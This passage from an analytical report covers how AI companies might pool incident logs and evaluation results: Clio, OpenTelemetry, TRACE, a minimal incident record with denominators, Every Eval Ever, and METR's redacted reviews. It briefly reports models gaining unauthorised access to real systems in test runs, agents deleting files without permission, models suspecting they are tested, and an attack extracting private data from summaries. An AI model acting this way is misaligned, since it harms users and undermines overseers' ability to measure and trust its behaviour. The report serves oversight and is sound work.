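The offer also affected who came and what they asked. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that some users may have had low incomes, lived in countries that ban ChatGPT, or wanted to get prohibited content from the model. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that the offer may have encouraged sensitive or disallowed requests. Tamkin and colleagues compared WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M with conversations on Anthropic's own site. Coding made up 15–25% of each, but WildChat had many requests to write prompts for image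 generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more people testing what models could do. A failure rate measured in WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M may not hold for ordinary customers.

WildChat-4.8M, a larger successor, has further problems. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used it to repeat an analysis of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which the researchers could not release. They first removed 677,000 conversations linked to 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks. They also excluded data from September 2024 onwards from their main results, because daily conversations had begun to spike and much of the activity did not look like conversation. A free chatbot with no login apparently attracts automated software as well as people.

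Donated logs also go out of date quickly. Maury's old wind readings stayed useful for decades, but models change every few months. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) analysed 100,000 conversations from the original WildChat, mostly with GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Even the newest conversation was almost two years old when the study came out. The study can still help identify kinds of failure worth looking for, but it can't show how often current models fail in those ways.

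### Publishing summaries instead

A company can keep its conversations private and publish a description of them. Anthropic's Clio does this with language models, so that no employee has to read the originals. Suppose a user gives her name and village and asks for help appealing a parking fine. Tamkin and colleagues describe these steps:

1. A model notes the topic of each conversation and omits private details. The parking conversation becomes something like "appealing a parking fine".
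2. Software converts each topic into a list of numbers, with similar topics getting similar numbers, and groups the ones that are close together.
3. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model reads samples from each remaining group and writes a title and summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any group whose description still contains private information.
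6. Clio sorts the groups, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings that an analyst can browse.

In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, while a person who spent one minute on each would need almost 1,700 hours. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a company not to examine its chats, although an agent's log can be far longer than a chat and so cost more to process.

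Privacy is a better reason for caution. Tamkin and colleagues could not mathematically guarantee that the summaries protect users, so they relied on several imperfect layers of protection. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) later showed that an attacker can extract private information from such summaries.

Clio's privacy rules also hide rare harms. Suppose a chatbot gives a certain kind of dangerous advice in one conversation out of 50,000. A sample of a million conversations would contain about 20 cases. If Clio discards groups smaller than 50, an example threshold that *CLIOPATRA* gives, the published results will omit these cases, just as they would omit a single disastrous conversation. The company could examine 2.5 million conversations, for about $1,200 at the 2024 price, and expect 50 cases, but they would appear only if Clio grouped them together.

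When Anthropic uses Clio to catch misuse, it switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Staff can then trace results to individual accounts, so only a few authorised people see them. In one case Clio revealed a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Anthropic therefore can't publish results from the version of Clio that is most useful for safety.

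Companies have since published much about ordinary use. Anthropic's Economic Index, started in February 2025, sorts conversations by the work tasks they involve. In September 2025, OpenAI published a study of what people do with ChatGPT. Software classified the messages so that researchers didn't have to read them. These reports provide part of the denominator for a rate of harm, but they mostly cover what people use AI for and include much less about how often it harms them.

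That choice of subject is unsurprising. Tamkin and colleagues say competitive pressure discourages companies from releasing even usage data, because rivals could learn about their customers from it. A count of harmful answers could also help someone suing the company. Because the company decides what to count and when to publish, readers can't tell whether it left out less favorable results.

### One format for many agents

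Records from AI agents are also hard to pool because thousands of companies run agents, each with its own software. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, sets common formats for the records that engineers use to monitor computer systems. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* extends these formats to AI agents. A company that adopts the format can read its records with any compatible monitoring tool, so it has a reason to adopt it even if it never shares the records.

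Every record must include the operation the agent performed and the provider of the model it used. Where possible, it also includes the model requested, the agent's name and version, and a conversation ID. Other recommended fields include the amount of text processed and the reason the model stopped. The instructions and messages are "Opt-In", so the standard record leaves them out.

This default makes the records easier to share, because they don't have to contain anything a customer typed. It also makes them less informative. The error field covers technical faults, such as a server timing out, so an agent that books the wrong day without any such fault would leave a record that looks like a success.

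Even the recorded name of the provider can be wrong, OpenTelemetry warns, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and pass them on to other companies' models. Someone counting failures by developer could then blame the wrong company.

The format is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that the project has moved its AI conventions to a separate location, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they had no official release by 21 August 2026. A common format only makes records comparable, and each company still decides whether to share its own.

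### Proving that a record is genuine

Readers of pooled records also have to trust that contributors did not alter them. PayNet solved this problem by auditing its lenders, which would be difficult with thousands of AI deployers. TRACE, a standard that the Linux Foundation took over on 25 August 2026, offers a technical check. OPAQUE, a company that sells secure computing, developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute.

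TRACE relies on processors that can certify what software is running on them. After an agent's session, the system produces a signed record that others can verify without contacting the company. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* names the model and its version, the type of processor, the policy in force and the sensitivity of the data. It shows that the agent called tools three times, but not what it did with them. The record contains a *hash* of the transcript, a short code calculated from its full text, instead of the transcript itself. If the company later gives the transcript to an investigator, the investigator can recalculate the hash to check whether anyone has edited the text, since changing a single character would change the hash.

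A company could therefore add a hash of every session to a shared dataset without revealing the sessions themselves, and produce a transcript only when an incident required it. This would suit a company worried about trade secrets, but it wouldn't help a researcher looking for patterns, because the hashes of two similar failures don't resemble each other.

Developers have shown some interest in TRACE. Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (2026) reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the TRACE library in ten weeks. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how many people use it. Version 0.1 was a preview for developers, with a warning that later versions might not work with it.

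Genuine records can still mislead if they are incomplete. A company could submit 999 genuine records of good sessions and leave out the one in which its agent deleted a customer's files. TRACE has a public registry that accepts new entries but does not allow anyone to remove old ones. If companies had to register every session as soon as it ended, before anyone judged how it went, they would find it harder to leave out the bad ones later. But the registry would show roughly how much business each company was doing, which many would refuse to reveal.

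### A record with five fields

A shared dataset could begin without full logs. A minimal record might contain only the model version, the type of task, the type and severity of the event, and the number of sessions the company examined. The number of sessions matters most, because nobody can interpret the other fields without it.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had done something problematic. The companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more. 30,000 incidents would mean that the models misbehaved in 10% of tests if there were 300,000 tests, but in only 0.1% if there were 30 million.

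Anthropic's July disclosure reported that models had gained unauthorised access to real systems in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Yellow cards cannot provide such a rate because they lack a denominator. The rate applies only to tests of hacking ability in which the models ran without their usual safeguards, so it is a poor guide to how the models behave for ordinary customers. Four of the six runs involved Claude Opus 4.7, but Anthropic gives only one total for all its models, so readers cannot tell whether Opus 4.7 was more likely to gain such access or was tested more. The minimal record avoids this problem by giving a separate denominator for each model version and type of task.

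Three invented companies that use the same model to edit code might pool their records as follows. Each company puts all its events of one kind in a single row.

| Company | Model version | Type of task | Type of event | Severity | Events found | Sessions examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M-3.1 | Editing code | Deleted a file without permission | File recovered | 12 | 400,000 |
| B | M-3.1 | Editing code | Deleted a file without permission | File recovered | 3 | 20,000 |
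| C | M-3.1 | Editing code | Deleted a file without permission | File recovered | 0 | 60,000 |

A database of incident reports would contain twelve from A, three from B and none from C, so A would look worst. But the rates calculated using the last column are 3 events per 100,000 sessions for A and 15 for B. If B's true rate were the same as A's, the expected number of events in B's sample would be 0.6, and the chance of finding three or more would be only about 2%. B should probably check how it has set up the model.

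C found no events in 60,000 sessions. By the rule of three, this rules out only rates above 5 per 100,000 sessions, so C may be no safer than A. C's record is still useful because it shows that C looked for events.

This record also weakens some of the usual objections to sharing. It includes no text from customers, and it need not reveal how much business a company does, because the last field counts only the sessions examined. A company can examine a random 100,000 sessions whether it handles a million a year or a billion. If only one hospital uses a certain model version for a certain task, readers could still guess where the record came from. A neutral intermediary could hold back such rows until a second contributor joined.

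The weak point is that companies can mean different things by "examined". Company A might search its sessions for a few keywords, while company B has a capable model read every session in full. To compare them, each could plant 100 known failures among its sessions and count how many its method finds. If A's method finds 20 of the 100 and B's finds all of them, A's corrected rate is 3 / 0.2 = 15 per 100,000, the same as B's. The apparent difference would have come entirely from B's more careful search. It may therefore be worth adding the detection rate as a sixth field. This would not eliminate under-reporting, but contributors could measure part of it.

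The rate also depends on which sessions a company examines. If B examined only sessions that customers had complained about, its rate would be far too high. A company could also examine ten samples and submit the one with the fewest events. The organisers could make this harder by choosing the sample themselves, such as by drawing random session numbers, or by letting an outside auditor check the original logs. In July Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

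Counting sessions also makes reciprocal access easier to enforce. SAFE can't set a quota for incidents, but every company that runs a model has sessions to examine. Each member could be asked to examine 100,000 sessions a year in exchange for the pooled rates. B would then learn, for example, that its agents delete files five times as often as A's. The first member would still have no rate to compare with its own unless the founder had published one.

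## How are AI evaluation results shared, and what holds sharing back?

Companies that share logs have to protect their customers' privacy and work out how many sessions they examined. Evaluation results avoid both problems, because a test usually involves no customers and its designer knows how many attempts the model made. But "sharing an evaluation" can mean sharing any of four things.

In SWE-bench Verified, for example, the score is the share of the 500 software problems that a model fixes. The test items are the problem reports and the checks on each fix. The transcripts show what the model read, wrote and ran on each attempt. The setup is everything someone else would need to repeat the run, including the exact model version, its instructions, the agent software around it and the limits on time and attempts. Developers publish scores they are proud of, and many testers keep the items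 secret to prevent contamination. The setup is the easiest to leave out because a score looks complete without it.

### One model, two scores

Meta's 2023 model LLaMA 65B has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to the programs that ran the test. A model that scored 55 would rank below LLaMA by the first score and above it by the second. Averaging the two scores would not resolve this, because it gives about 56, a result that neither program produced.

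Sometimes scores differ only because of how they were calculated. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. It equals *e*^(*L*/*N*), where *L* is the model's total prediction error and *N* is the length of the text. Some programs measure length in words, and others in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. Batzner and colleagues calculated perplexity both ways from the same total error.

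| Model | Perplexity per token | Perplexity per word |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 12.29 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 8.79 |

Comparing OPT's per-token figure with Llama's per-word figure gives a gap of 2.1, but the true gap is 5.4 per token or 3.5 per word. A reader who knows how many tokens and words the text contains can convert one figure into the other.

No such conversion exists for agent software. CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. On this test, switching from a program called CORE-Agent to Anthropic's Claude Code made one of two models, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, substantially more accurate and the other less accurate. Researchers therefore can't convert one program's scores into the other's by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

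### A common format for existing results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, launched Every Eval Ever in February 2026. The project consists of a schema for evaluation results, software that converts existing results to the schema, and a public repository on Hugging Face. The schema has fields for who ran the test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used and how they calculated the score. An optional second file holds the model's answer to each item.

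Testers already have much of this information in their files. Inspect, the British government's free testing program, saves a log of each run with its settings and the model's answers. Every Eval Ever can convert logs from Inspect and two other widely used programs, so contributors who used one of them don't have to retype anything.

By 4 May 2026, the repository had more than 200,000 results from over a hundred contributions, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. It fills roughly 0.4% of the 50 million or so possible pairs of model and benchmark, with an average of about nine results per model. These gaps limit direct comparisons, which need results for both models on the same benchmark. Still, Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating the runs would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so researchers gain a lot by checking the repository first.

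Seeding filled the repository quickly, but the results were missing many details of how the evaluations were set up. This table shows the share of results that include each detail, averaged over the 31 formats the results came in.

| Detail | Share of results that include it |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Service that ran the model | 27% |
| Temperature (how random the answers are) | 23% |
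| Limit on the length of the answer | 23% |

Even these figures make reporting look better than it is, because they give a small format as much weight as a large one. If each result counts equally, only 2% of results include the name of the service that ran the model. This is a serious gap because the same model can give different answers on different services.

The gaps exist because Every Eval Ever requires only a few fields, to avoid excluding most of the results already published. MITRE faced the same choice with the records that companies donated to CVE, and held back the vague ones until donors supplied more information. Every Eval Ever instead accepts incomplete results and lets readers judge their worth. When two results conflict, as with LLaMA's two scores, it keeps both.

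### What transcripts can reveal

Researchers who can see a model's answer to each test item can find mistakes that don't show up in its overall score. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 tests on three models and compared their results, answer by answer, with the official results from HELM, a testing program developed at Stanford.

On one reasoning test, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, each scored zero. In the new run, the model answered and got a few right. The official zeros apparently came from a fault in the service that ran Pythia, but anyone who saw only the score would have blamed the model. On another test, the two runs used different questions despite following the same instructions, because the order of the rows in a data file had changed. On a third, about 92% of the item scores matched, and random variation in the answers could explain the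 mismatches.

Safety tests need this kind of check at least as much. A model that returns nothing gives no dangerous advice, so a fault like Pythia's could produce a perfect safety score.

### Who supplies results, and what they get

Every Eval Ever relies on researchers and people who run leaderboards. Volunteers can also copy scores from papers and websites, so developers' results can appear in it even if the developers contribute nothing. EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how contributors can make a score appear on the model's Hugging Face page, with a link to the full record. The project also offers co-authorship to significant contributors. These rewards suit academics, but a company that already advertises its scores gains little from having them on another web page.

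Epoch AI's benchmarking hub needs even fewer contributors, because it combines scores from tests that Epoch runs itself with results that others have published. That makes the hub useful to readers from the start, but it can't include results that developers keep private.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards turned off, and both published their findings that August. In one of OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them but made more errors. OpenAI warned that the comparison was not exact, partly because each company knew its own models better.

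An exchange between two companies doesn't need critical mass, but each has to value the other's contribution highly. In the participation model, with a cost of 10 and a private return of 2, each company's tests must be worth more than 8 to the other. That is plausible here because a company designs tests for the failures it has thought of, and a competitor may have thought of different ones. The exchange also required fairly little of each company because the models were already public.

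Government institutes have pooled tests too. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1, a Meta model that anyone could download. Each institute could run its own copy, so no developer had to grant access. Later exercises included more countries. The exercises helped the institutes test in similar ways, but they couldn't reveal anything about unreleased models.

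For unreleased models, institutes depend on developers' consent. Chris Elmore, answering for the Foreign Office in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), wrote on 3 December that the UK AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before release. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Both can be true, since a developer can submit most of its models and still withhold one. The AI Security Institute also plans to publish details of new international technical standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

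| Effort | Who supplies results | Who can read them | What suppliers get back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | Researchers, leaderboards and volunteers | Anyone | A link on the model's page, sometimes co-authorship |
| Epoch AI's hub | Epoch AI and published sources | Anyone | Little |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each other | Anyone, once published | A competitor's tests of their own models |
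| Government testing before release | Developers, by giving access | The institute, and the public in part | Expert testing before customers find the faults |

### More access, more redaction

Developers also show private results to outside evaluators, who act as neutral intermediaries and publish their conclusions. The best-known evaluator is METR, a non-profit. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, though by August three of the four had not joined the SAFE proposal for sharing incidents.

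METR has worked with Anthropic repeatedly in 2026, on varying terms. For a March review, METR (2026) received a copy of Anthropic's risk report that included five passages left out of the public version. In September, METR (2026) summarised an early assessment of the model Claude Mythos 5.1. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October. The largest study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out in November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

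| Month | What METR used | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview and a few tests of its own | Could review and edit it | METR approved the final version |
| October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could redact it or veto publication | Anthropic made no redactions |
| November | Data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and staff interviews | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

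The number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a company is, because a company has less to redact when it shows evaluators less confidential information. The October review looks the most open by this measure, since Anthropic removed nothing from it, but the reviewers had worked only from the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. By November METR had seen far more, so Anthropic had more to remove.

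Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team "employee-like access", which Anthropic had announced in October. It explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the information and publish their reasoning.

METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow the acceleration. Readers therefore got METR's estimate but little of the evidence that would help them judge whether the trend will continue. According to METR, Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that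 could accelerate other AI developers".

METR kept some safeguards for its readers. It could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and say whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It could also disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company with full control over the text would probably have removed that finding.

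The redactions soon led Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, to ask Anthropic for the full report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, under the same title, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

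Anthropic's reason is a good one for withholding the evidence from competitors but a weaker one for withholding it from a committee that doesn't build AI, although such a committee could leak it. The participation model treats *v*, the value of a record to its readers, and *c*, the cost of sharing it, as independent. With this kind of evidence they rise together, because the details that would teach other developers the most would also hurt Anthropic the most if revealed.

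### The dispute at OpenAI

Even when a company agrees to share, individual employees have to decide what to send. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI and the researchers disagree about the reason.

OpenAI fired AI safety researchers after an investigation that it said had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied firing them over safety concerns or for speaking out, and said its work required a high degree of trust.

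ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives the researchers' account of their firing. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he was given no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers' letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

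Neither account describes the information that was shared, so an outsider can't tell whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. The dismissals could discourage sharing either way. The researchers feared that the company's statements about them had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow has a strong reason to send an evaluator less information, or to ask a lawyer first. Pilots who report to NASA know in advance which reports qualify for the waiver of penalties. Employees who deal with evaluators need equally clear rules, because they risk their jobs for cooperation that the company gets credit for.

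### What a complete record would leave open

Evaluation results would be hard to interpret even if all of them were published. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that models often suspect they are being tested, so a shared result may not show how a model behaves in ordinary use. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing personally, notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that when companies report scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra adds that companies don't make standardised claims about risk that someone else could cleanly verify. A common format for scores doesn't supply such claims.

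### How far CVE's method goes

The way CVE started is the closest historical match for collecting published AI evaluation results. MITRE started CVE by matching existing records to common names, and Every Eval Ever began the same way. Its converters do much of the matching, and its standard model names let users match a model's results in a paper to its results on a leaderboard.

The method works less well for the setup. A reviewer of the coalition's schema asked whether tests of one model with different settings should share an ID, according to the EvalEval Coalition's *Review summary*. Every run gets its own ID, because Batzner and colleagues didn't want to assume that any fixed list of settings would identify an evaluation. They leave readers to work out which runs are duplicates. Two people can use a CVE number to see that they have found the same flaw, but two testers who run the same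 model in exactly the same way get different IDs and can't tell from those alone that their results belong together.

Setups also change as models improve. A newer model may need different agent software or more time to reason, and testing it under the old conditions could understate what it can do. Suppose model A scores 40% with the old setup and 50% with the new one, and a newer model, B, scores 60% with the new setup. We can't work out B's score with the old setup by subtracting the same ten points, because the CORE-Bench results show that a change of software can help one model and hurt another. B's old score could be 45% or 65%, and somebody has to run B with the old setup to find out. By contrast, a flaw in version 2 of a program is the same whichever scanner finds it.

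CVE's method also doesn't work for results that developers keep private. Outside researchers can expose a software flaw without the vendor's help, but they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, so keeping quiet is much safer for an AI company than for a software vendor.

For private results, the WHO's drug monitoring programme is a better precedent, because its first members already had their own reports. The leading AI developers also have plenty of results. Four of them have let METR, an evaluator, examine their internal risks, but they did not open their records to one another. AI developers would be sharing results with their competitors, whereas national drug regulators lost nothing when another country read their reports.
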